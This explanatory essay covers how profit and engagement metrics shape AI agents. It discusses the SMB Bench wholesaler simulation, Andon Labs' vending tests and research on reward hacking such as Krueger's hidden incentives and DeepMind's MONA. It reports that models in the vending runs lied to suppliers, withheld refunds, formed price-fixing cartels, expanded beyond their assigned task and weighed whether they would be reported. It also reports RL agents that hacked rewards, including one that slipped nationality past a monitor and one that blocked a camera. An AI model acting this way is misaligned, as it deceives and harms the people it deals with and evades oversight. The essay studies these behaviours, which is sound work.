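A seller with seven messages doesn't need to plan far ahead. Shardul Bansal, Seth Schilbe and Jarrod Barnes of Oro AI built a longer test, SMB Bench, which they describe in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. For 90 days, a model buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler that sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Each morning the model starts a new conversation with only the firm's records and its own notebook. It checks suppliers' offers, places orders and decides whether to cover shortages by buying locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Its score is the change in the firm's value over the 90 days.

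Mistakes in this business often show up late or not at all. When a shelf is empty, the sales records don't include what shoppers would have bought. Emergency purchases keep customers supplied but use up cash needed for later stock. In some versions of the simulation, restaurants also react to poor service, and the firm loses two thirds of their orders after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short. The model cannot write to customers, so it can keep them only by delivering. This removes most of the opportunity for manipulation that existed in the bargaining studies.

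The researchers first gave 16 leading models this job with profit as a stated goal. A fixed buying rule earned $6,412 a quarter on average. Only three models beat it, led by GPT-6 Astra with $7,749, and a script based on wholesalers' practices earned $10,795. Nine of the models played 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 21.4% of those quarters, the model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused orders to fall, but in just 3.7% it also protected all six customers within three days of writing that.

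### One order among hundreds

Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions deserve credit for a later result, and it is hard with profit. Suppose a wholesaler orders $400 more produce than usual to fill a restaurant's order completely. The cost appears in its accounts that day. The extra produce brings in only $350 because some of it sells at a markdown, so by the end of the week the purchase looks like a $50 mistake. But a short delivery would have led the restaurant to cut its future orders. After three weeks, the business the wholesaler kept has added $350 in profit, so the extra produce has earned $300 overall.

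The accounts don't connect that $350 to the order. The buyer has placed hundreds of other orders since then, demand has gone up and down, and trucks have arrived late. Suppose these make quarterly profit vary with a standard deviation of $2,000. Detecting the $300 difference would then take about 710 quarters with the extra order and another 710 without it, by the rule of thumb used earlier for advertisements (16 × variance / difference², here 16 × 2,000² / 300²).

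Bansal and colleagues first tried to avoid waiting 90 days for a reward by scoring each morning's onion order on its own. Training raised that score, but profit over the full 90 days fell. Onions share trucks, storage space and cash with the firm's other goods, so an order that looked good for onions could be bad for the firm. After this small case of reward hacking, the researchers moved toward a reward that counts the whole quarter.

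### Four attempts from one morning

SMB Bench reduces the noise by replaying a business up to a recorded morning, from which several attempts continue with the same demand and supplier delays. The variance of the difference between two attempts' profits is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

When two attempts share the same luck, their results have a large covariance, so most of the noise cancels in the comparison. If the model's own later choices still create a standard deviation of $500, the invented example needs about 44 attempts of each kind instead of 710. If the simulator also repeats every later order, a single pair of attempts is enough.

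The researchers also used replay to study 50 cases where a model wrote in its notes that it should order more stock. The models had raised their orders in only eight of them. When the researchers replayed the cases with the orders from the notes, the firm's value rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

For RL, they started from 16 mornings between day 60 and day 85, which stronger models had reached in earlier runs. Their model, Qwen3.8-27B, made four attempts from each. An attempt scored 1 if it ended the quarter with more profit than the stronger model had, and 0 if it didn't or if it crashed. Its advantage was

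*A* = (score − group mean) / group mean

so a single winner among four got +3 and each loser −1. In one group, the stronger model had finished the quarter with a loss of $3,632:

| Attempt | Produce bought in the first three days | Shortfalls over the next 30 days | Quarter's result | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,364 kg | 19 kg | −$2,725 | +1 |
| 2 | 956 kg | 30 kg | −$2,883 | +1 |
| 3 | 667 kg | 110 kg | −$3,725 | −1 |
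| 4 | 642 kg | 60 kg | −$3,737 | −1 |

The two attempts that bought more at the start had fewer shortages and smaller losses. But each attempt's advantage applied to everything the model wrote over the remaining mornings, including any bad orders in a winning attempt. Replay makes the comparison fair, but only repetition across many groups can identify the decisions that mattered. The model learned nothing from half of the 16 groups, because all four attempts won or all four lost.

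Replay also reduces computation, because the model works through at most 30 mornings instead of 90. The whole training run cost about $606.

The researchers also tried rewarding profit in dollars, starting from the same mornings, but this worked worse. They scored a crashed attempt as a loss of about $65,000. If one attempt crashes and the other three each lose $20,000, those three look excellent by comparison, even if the stronger model did far better. With this reward, the share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69% over four updates, while the yes-or-no reward kept it at 94% or higher.

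### Better instructions, steadier habits

The first three rows of the table come from 24 recorded mornings on day 60, each continued to the end of the quarter. The last row comes from 12 full quarters at a business the researchers had kept sealed until the end. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Change | Gain in profit per quarter | Attempts that beat the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating strong models' recorded actions | Not comparable: 17 of 24 attempts broke down | 0 of 24 |
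| Newer base model (Qwen3.8 instead of Qwen3.6) | +$2,944 ± $1,038 | From 1 to 2 of 24 |
| Better instructions | +$959 ± $332 | From 2 to 9 of 24 |
| RL, with the instructions held fixed | +$1,489 ± $1,133 | Not reported |

The newer model lost much less money but still rarely won. Instructions on how to estimate demand when a shelf had been empty, along with wholesalers' advice, gave a smaller average gain than the newer model did but many more wins. Over full quarters at another business, however, the same instructions made results worse at first. Five of 12 quarters broke down, four because the model's output grew too long and one because it kept misusing its tools. The researchers then limited the length of the model's work and added two rules from the training businesses' records, including one to protect every customer from the first day. With those changes, the untrained model went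 from an average loss of $8,599 under the original prompt to a profit of $1,216, although part of that gain came from fewer breakdowns.

With the final instructions, the RL-trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter at the sealed business, and the untrained model lost $5,984. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −$730 to +$3,710, so training may not have reduced losses. A single quarter, in which a supplier became unreliable, accounts for 60% of the average gain. In that quarter, the trained model lost $3,182 and the untrained model lost $13,913.

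The change in behavior is clearer. Both models identified the effects of empty shelves in roughly 85% of cases, but the trained model switched off customer protection an average of once per quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. It lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, while the untrained model did so in three. People who had read the records devised the strategy of protecting customers, and RL made the model follow it more consistently.

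This consistency also revealed that the trained model kept too little stock. It held less than a day's stock on average, while suppliers took 1.3 days to deliver, so it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases. GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190 on them at the same business and made a profit of $1,969. One of the added instructions, to keep stock low enough to avoid markdowns, probably contributed. RL had little chance to correct the habit, because every training attempt began on day 60 or later and so couldn't show the effects of starting the quarter with too little stock.

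### A quarter that happens only once

A real wholesaler would need 1,420 quarters of its own results, or 355 years, to learn the value of the invented $400 order. A chain with hundreds of branches could randomly assign some to hold more stock, much as Meta assigned advertisers to AdLlama, but would still have to wait for each quarter to end. A firm with one warehouse has to rely on judgment or a simulation.

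A simulation built from the firm's own records would lack any information missing from those records. If a product sold 9 kg on a day when its shelf was empty for half the opening hours, following the instructions in SMB Bench gives an estimated true demand of 18 kg. Researchers can check this estimate in the simulator, where the true demand is known, but a real shop never finds out what customers who saw an empty shelf would have bought. A firm that has always delivered in full also has no data on how the restaurants it supplies would react to a short delivery.

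Bansal and colleagues had to design that reaction themselves. They fitted shopping patterns to public data and consulted wholesalers, but they used no private company records and included only delayed effects large enough to matter for profit. A model trained in SMB Bench therefore learns what customer loyalty is worth under its designers' assumptions. If real restaurants are more forgiving than the simulated ones, the habits it learned would waste money on emergency purchases.

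Failed experiments also do much less damage in a simulator. About two thirds of the 64 attempts in the RL run either crashed or earned no more than the recorded run, but they used only computing time. At a real firm, the same failures would have meant spoiled produce and lost customers.

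## Profit as a stated goal: AI-run vending businesses

A company can also tell a finished model to make money without training it on profit. Andon Labs, a San Francisco firm that tests AI agents, has done this with more than 60 models, first in simulated vending businesses and later, with a few of them, in real shops. Profit is the stated goal in these tests and a way to rank the models, but the models learn nothing lasting from their results.

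### One machine, one year, one number

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year, starting with $500. The model looks for wholesalers online, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it misses more than 10 payments in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

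The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. Under its instructions, the model is "judged solely" on this balance, so unsold stock and customer goodwill count for nothing on the last day. Andon Labs lists the weekday, season, weather and price among the factors that affect sales, but does not list reputation. Ignoring a refund request therefore apparently doesn't hurt the model's later sales. In SMB Bench, by contrast, restaurants ordered less from the wholesaler after incomplete deliveries.

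In the multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored separately. Competition pushes prices down, and all five models with balances for both versions in the table below earned less in the Arena. The Arena also puts more pressure on the models. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for its model Mythos Preview, the Arena's instructions include a threat to shut down agents that earn less than their rivals.

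The benchmark could still influence training indirectly if a developer compared candidate models by their balances before choosing one to release. There is no public evidence that any developer has done so, though Inc. reports that Anthropic discussed Opus 4.6's result in the system card it published with the model.

### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with an average of $8,018, beating the previous record of $5,478 held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model achieved this partly by withholding refunds and inventing rival quotes to get lower prices from suppliers. In the Arena, it organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that it sent competitors to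 expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors in trouble.

Opus 4.7 earned more, $10,937, and behaved similarly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned less on its own, $7,524, but beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.5's tactics "clean," according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Andon Labs later confirmed part of this, writing that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

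Opus 4.8 followed in May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model did not lie about refunds or use supplies to control a competitor's prices, both of which earlier Claude models had done. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, then agreed to the deal and raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. When it declined such deals, the reason seemed to be the risk of a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics.

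Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7, but this is weak evidence that honesty reduces profit, because most of its mistakes had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' even after sales had stopped. It did much better when Andon Labs had it reason less, perhaps because it then filled its working memory less often and forgot less.

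Negotiation is the one weakness that may be connected to honesty. Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and talked them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But Opus 4.7 may also have been the better negotiator, and we can't tell from these runs how much of the difference came from lying and how much from skill.

Claude Fable 5 returned to collusion in June. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, GPT-5.5 never did, and Fable 5 still finished behind both. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) quotes the model calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considering it later in the same run as "market stabilization".

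Because five games are so few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about 10% of the time. The difference is probably real, but 24 runs are too few to be sure. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but it also coordinated more than twice as often per email.

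### Opus 5 alone and in company

In July, Claude Opus 5 set a solo record with an average of $11,182, which was $245 more than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs gives margins of ±$2,094 and ±$1,181 for the two averages, so the models were effectively tied.

The July Arena games were a separate test. Opus 5 played six of them against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to TechFeed, Sol won with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Some press reports treated the two tests as one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), for example, describes the $11,182 as the result of a year of competition. Opus 5 set that record in the solo test, where it had no competitors, so its cartels can't have contributed to it.

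Some of the misconduct, such as refusing refunds, earned little. By Andon Labs' count, Sol paid $655 in refunds in the Arena and Opus 5 paid $8.54, yet Sol won. Refusing refunds gained Opus 5 at most about $424 per run, or 6% of its final balance. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 never lied to customers directly but deliberately ignored messages from people who were owed money.

### The models since August

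Andon Labs has since tested four newer models, three of them in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 24, 2026). The table lists them with their predecessors. Balances in the Arena column can be compared only between models that played each other.

| Model | Solo balance | Arena result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed a cartel | Withheld refunds, invented quotes, misled competitors |
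| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lost to GPT-5.5 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Beat Opus 4.7 | Cited real prices, refused to collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000, second of three | Joined or proposed cartels in every game, invented quotes, ignored refund requests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400, first of three | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
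| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not reported | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530, first of three | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930, third of three | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094, second of three | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

The best solo result came from a model that never lied, so a high balance doesn't require dishonesty. But GPT-6 Sol came close while lying to suppliers and selling stock it had promised to withdraw, so dishonesty doesn't reliably lower the balance.

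In its September post, Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote the message, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. One of Opus 5.5's emails clearly meets this standard. The model took the prices it had paid a distributor, multiplied them by about 0.79, and presented the results to a new supplier as its old prices. It also claimed to have bought from the distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

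Such lies can save more money than refusing refunds. On day 6 of another solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. If the machine sold 10 sodas a day, saving 35 cents on each would add up to about $1,250 over the rest of the year. That is three times the most that Opus 5 gained per run by refusing refunds. An honest request might have won part of the discount, but nobody has measured how much.

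### Wholesaling, dependence and broken truces

Some models tried to expand, although they had only been asked to run one machine. Opus 5 started a wholesale business in the Arena and planned to install a second machine, according to Inc. Russia. It offered rivals discounts on stock if they kept their retail prices at the level it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

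Buying in bulk and reselling to the shop next door is ordinary business. The condition attached to the discount is more troubling, because it uses supplies to control a rival's prices. Both are better evidence of agency than anything AdLlama or the character chatbots did, since the benefit comes only after several further steps and depends on how someone else reacts. However, Fable 5's remark is evidence only of a plan in the model's reasoning, which may have no effect.

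The truces also required the models to look ahead. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for bottled drinks that cost $1.50 each. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them. If the truce holds, each sells 10 and earns 10 × $0.65 = $6.50. A machine that undercuts the others by a cent and takes every sale earns 30 × $0.64 = $19.20, which is $12.70 more that day. If the others respond by cutting prices to cost, it then forgoes the $6.50 a day it would have earned under the truce and is worse off within two days. Undercutting is therefore profitable only if the punishment is mild or the game is nearly over.

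The punishment was mild in this case, because Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price the next day and all three still made nearly the full cartel profit. Although Sol had broken the agreement first, it then complained to the simulated management that Opus 5 had broken it and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified. The management accepted complaints throughout the games but never acted on them. Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

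Much of the success in these tests still comes from ordinary business habits, and a model that schemes against its competitors will lose if it leaves its own machine empty. According to Andon Labs, the top models work at a steady rate all year and find products at good prices by negotiating hard or switching suppliers.

### Would they do it outside a game?

Roland Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model had worked out it was in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that cheats simulated customers might still treat real ones fairly, just as people can bluff at poker without becoming swindlers. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, accepts that the models recognized the simulation, but argues that people can generally tell a game from real life and that nobody has yet shown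 the same of these models. His argument justifies caution, but it doesn't show that the models would cheat real customers.

The prompt is a second problem, because judging the model solely on its bank balance gives it a reason to refuse refunds, and the threat of shutdown strengthens that reason. But the prompt contains no instruction to lie, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra pursued the same goal without inventing prices, so the prompt probably brings out a disposition that differs between models. A developer could measure how much of the misconduct comes from the prompt by adding an instruction to deal honestly and rerunning the test. Similar instructions helped in the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, at least until training began to reward persuasion.

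Andon Labs's own explanation is that models misbehave if their training environments reward it, and then find ways to excuse themselves. That may be true, but a test of finished models can't show it, because outsiders don't know which rewards Anthropic or OpenAI used and none of these runs compares a model before and after training on profit.

Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the subject. It supplies AI-run vending machines to offices and charges the AI agents a fee for physical work such as restocking, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the company announced in September 2026 that it was opening its platform to others. This interest could bias its reports in either direction, because alarming quotes attract attention, but a firm that sells AI-run businesses also benefits when they look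 competent. The balances are harder to slant than the anecdotes, which the company selects from tens of millions of tokens of output per run.

### Anthropic's own assessment

According to TechFeed, Anthropic said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models and gave it a better score for misaligned behavior than Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. But Andon Labs' results suggest that Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 5, since it had stopped using most of the tactics that Opus 5 resumed.

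Both assessments could be correct. A general rate of deception depends on which situations the tests include, and a model can be honest in most conversations but lie to wholesalers when told to maximize profit. Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated approval, and standard benchmarks similarly often missed those models' harmful behavior toward particular users. A company that plans to let Opus 5 negotiate with its suppliers would learn more from the vending test than from a general rate of deception.

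Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games. The next model, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time, but it still invented prices and refused refunds. This suggests that improvements can be narrow. Anthropic may have trained specifically against cartels, or the model may have learned to recognize price-fixing as a legal matter without applying that lesson to routine business emails.

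### Shops with real customers

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, selling custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop lost money at first, and that Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. Adding an AI "CEO" caused new problems. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that a human briefly took over as CEO through a rigged election.

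A later machine at the Wall Street Journal did worse. It started with $1,000, and its purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock, and it went bankrupt. Customers in these offices manipulated the AI, which is easy to do when a model has learned to be helpful. Simulated customers who only buy snacks and ask for refunds don't test for this.

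Andon Labs moved on to a full-size shop in 2026. Luna, an agent running on a Claude model, manages Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, including its two human employees. The founders gave Luna $100,000 and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, so the whole budget would cover about 13 months' rent. They told Observer that they were testing what the agent could handle rather than seeking retail margins. By September, an SFGate reporter found the shop without customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Mona, another of the company's AI managers, has taken 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on a publicity event.

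None of these shops fairly tests whether the simulated tactics carry over to real businesses. An office vending machine has no AI competitor nearby to fix prices with, and the early shops used older models than the ones that ran the simulated cartels.

In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (published on December 5, 2026), three current models each started five businesses with $1,000 in real money apiece. They came up with the ideas, built websites, bought advertising and sold to the public for 77 hours.

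| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent the least. It concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. 新浪财经's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, attributes that conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Astra was still right about the ranking, because a business that closed immediately would have beaten all 15. Among Fable's businesses, the smallest loss came from one that sold nothing, and the largest from one that took in $338 from two orders of funeral programs.

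This flaw comes mostly from the time limit. A website and a first round of advertising are investments, but after 77 hours they appear in the profit figure as pure loss. Measuring profit after a year would give Fable's customers time to affect the result, though it would cost far more.

The rules prevented most of the tactics used in the vending simulation. The businesses had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and they could not contact strangers to sell to them. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Gemini 4 Neon still twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra interpreted the delivery rule too strictly and turned away paying customers, including an actor who played Santa and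 was available in time.

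## When an outcome metric rewards long-term planning and influence over people

In Andon Labs' 77-hour test, doing nothing would have been more profitable than running any of the businesses, but that might not have been true over a full year. The behavior a profit goal rewards therefore depends on the period over which profit is measured.

### Three conditions

The agency pressure an outcome metric creates depends largely on three things. The first is the horizon, or how far into the future an action's consequences still count toward the score. The second is the range of actions the system can take to affect the score, such as sending emails, spending money or setting prices. The third is whether the system can influence the people whose behavior produces the score, or change the records that hold it.

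AdLlama, which only wrote single texts, ranked low on all three. The model that ran the simulated wholesaler had a horizon of up to 90 days but could not write to customers. Vending agents had a year, an email account and rivals to bargain with, and some expanded into wholesaling without being asked.

An outcome metric rewards a system for influencing customers only if the system can reach them and the measurement period is long enough to include the results.

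### One day or two

Suppose a news app can choose stories in two ways. Policy A shows people what they already like. Policy B spends the first day getting them interested in an ongoing story they did not care about before. Policy B gets fewer clicks that day but more the next, because the readers' interests have changed.

| | First day | Second day | Score over one day | Score over both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
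| Policy A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Policy B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Training favors A if it scores only the first day and B if it scores both days equally. If the second day counts for a fraction γ of the first, B scores higher when 0.8 + 1.5γ > 1.0 + γ, or γ > 0.4. Even a two-day horizon can therefore reward changing the user.

The numbers are the same whether B is good or bad for the reader. They could describe a language course that is dull on the first day and rewarding on the second, or a feed that makes people anxious enough to keep checking it.

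Suppose the company trains its models only on single replies but chooses between two finished models with a week-long live test. One happens to behave like A and the other like B. The test counts both days, so the company keeps the one like B, even though training never rewarded it for changing anyone. Meta's seven-day tests of its character chatbots could have had this effect.

Selection can only keep a habit that some candidate already has. B scores 0.2 less on the first day, so thorough training on single replies might remove its habit before the live test. A habit that doesn't lower the first-day score, such as ending a reply with a cliffhanger, would be more likely to survive. In the behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, selection favors a pattern of thinking to the extent that the resulting behavior causes the pattern to be selected. Both a training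 update and a manager's choice between two versions are selection in this sense.

### Incentives that a comparison can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this effect in small simulations. It defines an incentive as present if some behavior would raise the score, and as hidden if the learner would not pick up that behavior even with unlimited training. The paper warns that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the metric stays the same.

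In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its past self. Cooperating lowers its score by 0.5 points now and raises it by 1 point in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting, but a learner that counts only the current round should always defect. Defection is the desired result because it means the learner isn't giving up points now to change its future situation.

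Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each still trained only on the current round.

This happened even when copying took place after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to start from a better position and look fitter. A one-day live test could go wrong in the same way if each version kept the users it had already changed.

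Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article increases a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. The audience typically ended up as a single type of reader. The simulation shows that selecting for accurate predictions can favor a system that makes its users more predictable. Because the researchers built in the ways recommendations affect readers, it can't show how strong those effects are on a real news site.

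Their remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. In the news app, this would mean reassigning readers at random each day. Suppose B's influence on a reader adds 0.7 points to whichever policy serves that reader next. On the second day, half of each policy's readers would have been influenced by B, which adds an average of 0.35 points to both policies. A finishes with 2.35 and B with 1.95, so the company would keep A. Swapping worked well in the simple games but not in the simulated recommender. It would also stop a company from detecting improvements that take time to benefit the user.

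### Whose preferences count

B's 1.5 points on the second day reflect readers' tastes after B has changed them. If those readers would have given the second day only 0.4 by their original tastes, B's total falls to 1.2, and A is clearly better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models this problem, using a scoring function that can change over time, including as a result of the system's actions.

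In that model, common ways of training recommenders and reward models most closely resemble objectives that reward a system for influencing what its users want. They can also reward "lock-in", which means keeping users' preferences as they are. For example, a music service might do best by keeping an easily pleased listener from developing more demanding tastes.

Judging every outcome by people's original preferences would remove the reward for changing them, but it would also penalize a good teacher. The study compares eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences change, and all of them either allow some undesirable influence or make the system too cautious.

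### Pinterest looks past the next click

Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images called Pins, has lengthened its horizon on purpose. Opening a Pin leads to related ones, and from those to more. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a reward that credits a recommendation with what the user does later in the session:

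*R* = Σ γ^(*i*−1) · *r_i*

Here *r_i* is the value of the user's *i*-th later action. Saves, downloads and screenshots count, but opening another Pin does not. If γ is 0.9 and each save is worth 1, a Pin that leads to saves at the second and fifth steps scores 0.90 + 0.66 = 1.56, even if nobody saves the original Pin.

Pinterest ultimately aims to get people to come back, but return visits are rare, delayed and hard to attribute to a particular recommendation. The researchers therefore looked for behavior within a day that predicts return visits. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

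Saving Pins, following related ones and engaging deeply with varied subjects predicted this change. After adjusting for how much people had seen, skimming many subjects predicted the opposite. The predictions were modestly accurate, scoring 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are also correlations, and people who are growing keener on Pinterest may simply save more.

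The live tests give better evidence. On Pinterest's home feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots increased time in the app by 0.10%, weekly users by about 0.1%, and successful sessions (those with at least one meaningful action) by 0.36%. These gains are small, but Pinterest has a very large audience.

Another reward penalized Pins that people opened and left within a second. It improved the home feed's overall figures at first, so a short test would have favored keeping it, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention falling among less frequent users. The researchers lowered the cutoff to half a second for that group, and both groups' trends became positive.

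This system has a longer horizon than a click predictor but very little agency. It uses records of past sessions to predict what usually follows a Pin, then ranks the available Pins. It can't write messages, invent content or adopt a new tactic. Wang and colleagues avoided full RL because it is hard to train and to deploy across the company's products.

One of their rewards does encourage changes in people's interests, by doubling the weight of training examples in which someone engages with a Pin unlike anything in their established interests. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%. Someone who came to look at wedding dresses and became interested in gardening may be delighted, but the reward would also count a new habit of browsing late at night.

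### Approval in place of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, propose a way to get useful foresight without rewarding a system for its long-term results. Ordinary RL chooses actions to maximize the reward now plus all expected later rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximizes only

*r* = *r*_now + *r*_approval

where *r*_approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In the news app, B starts with 0.8. An overseer who thinks the first day is good preparation can add 0.7, and B beats A. An overseer who thinks it will only make readers anxious adds nothing, and A wins, however many clicks the anxiety would have produced.

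The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings designed to encourage multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a later undeserved reward. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary RL taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. The MONA model got a lower measured score, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

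In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary RL, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it stressed how little money she had left over. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

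The third was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera and score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA stopped working when approval depended on results. In the loan setting, the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The model soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of the text, and the reward hacking returned.

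This is a serious limitation for outcome metrics, whose appeal is that they are based on results. Silver and Sutton object to human raters judging an action before seeing its consequences, which MONA requires. If an overseer can't foresee why an unusual sales strategy would work, the system won't learn it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably have missed AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake. But an overseer who can't foresee why a strategy would work also can't easily tell whether it is good or harmful.

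MONA also does not address single-step hacks, such as flattering the user, and the researchers consider MONA unnecessary for current systems. It covers only training, so if a company trained several models with MONA and then kept the one with the best monthly retention, that choice would again select for long-term results, much as population-based training did for Krueger's short-sighted learners.

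### Will competition lengthen the horizon?

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning will make society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Profit tracks value to customers fairly well at first, but Christiano expects that as systems improve, companies will earn more of it by manipulating people, capturing regulators and even stealing. This would be hard to correct because the measurements people rely on would still look good.

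The same essay's second argument is about agency. Training searches through many possible ways of behaving, and some of those that score well may belong to systems that perform well in order to gain influence. This argument requires more assumptions than the first, which requires only that systems optimize poor measures effectively. The evidence from advertising and chatbots bears mostly on the first argument.

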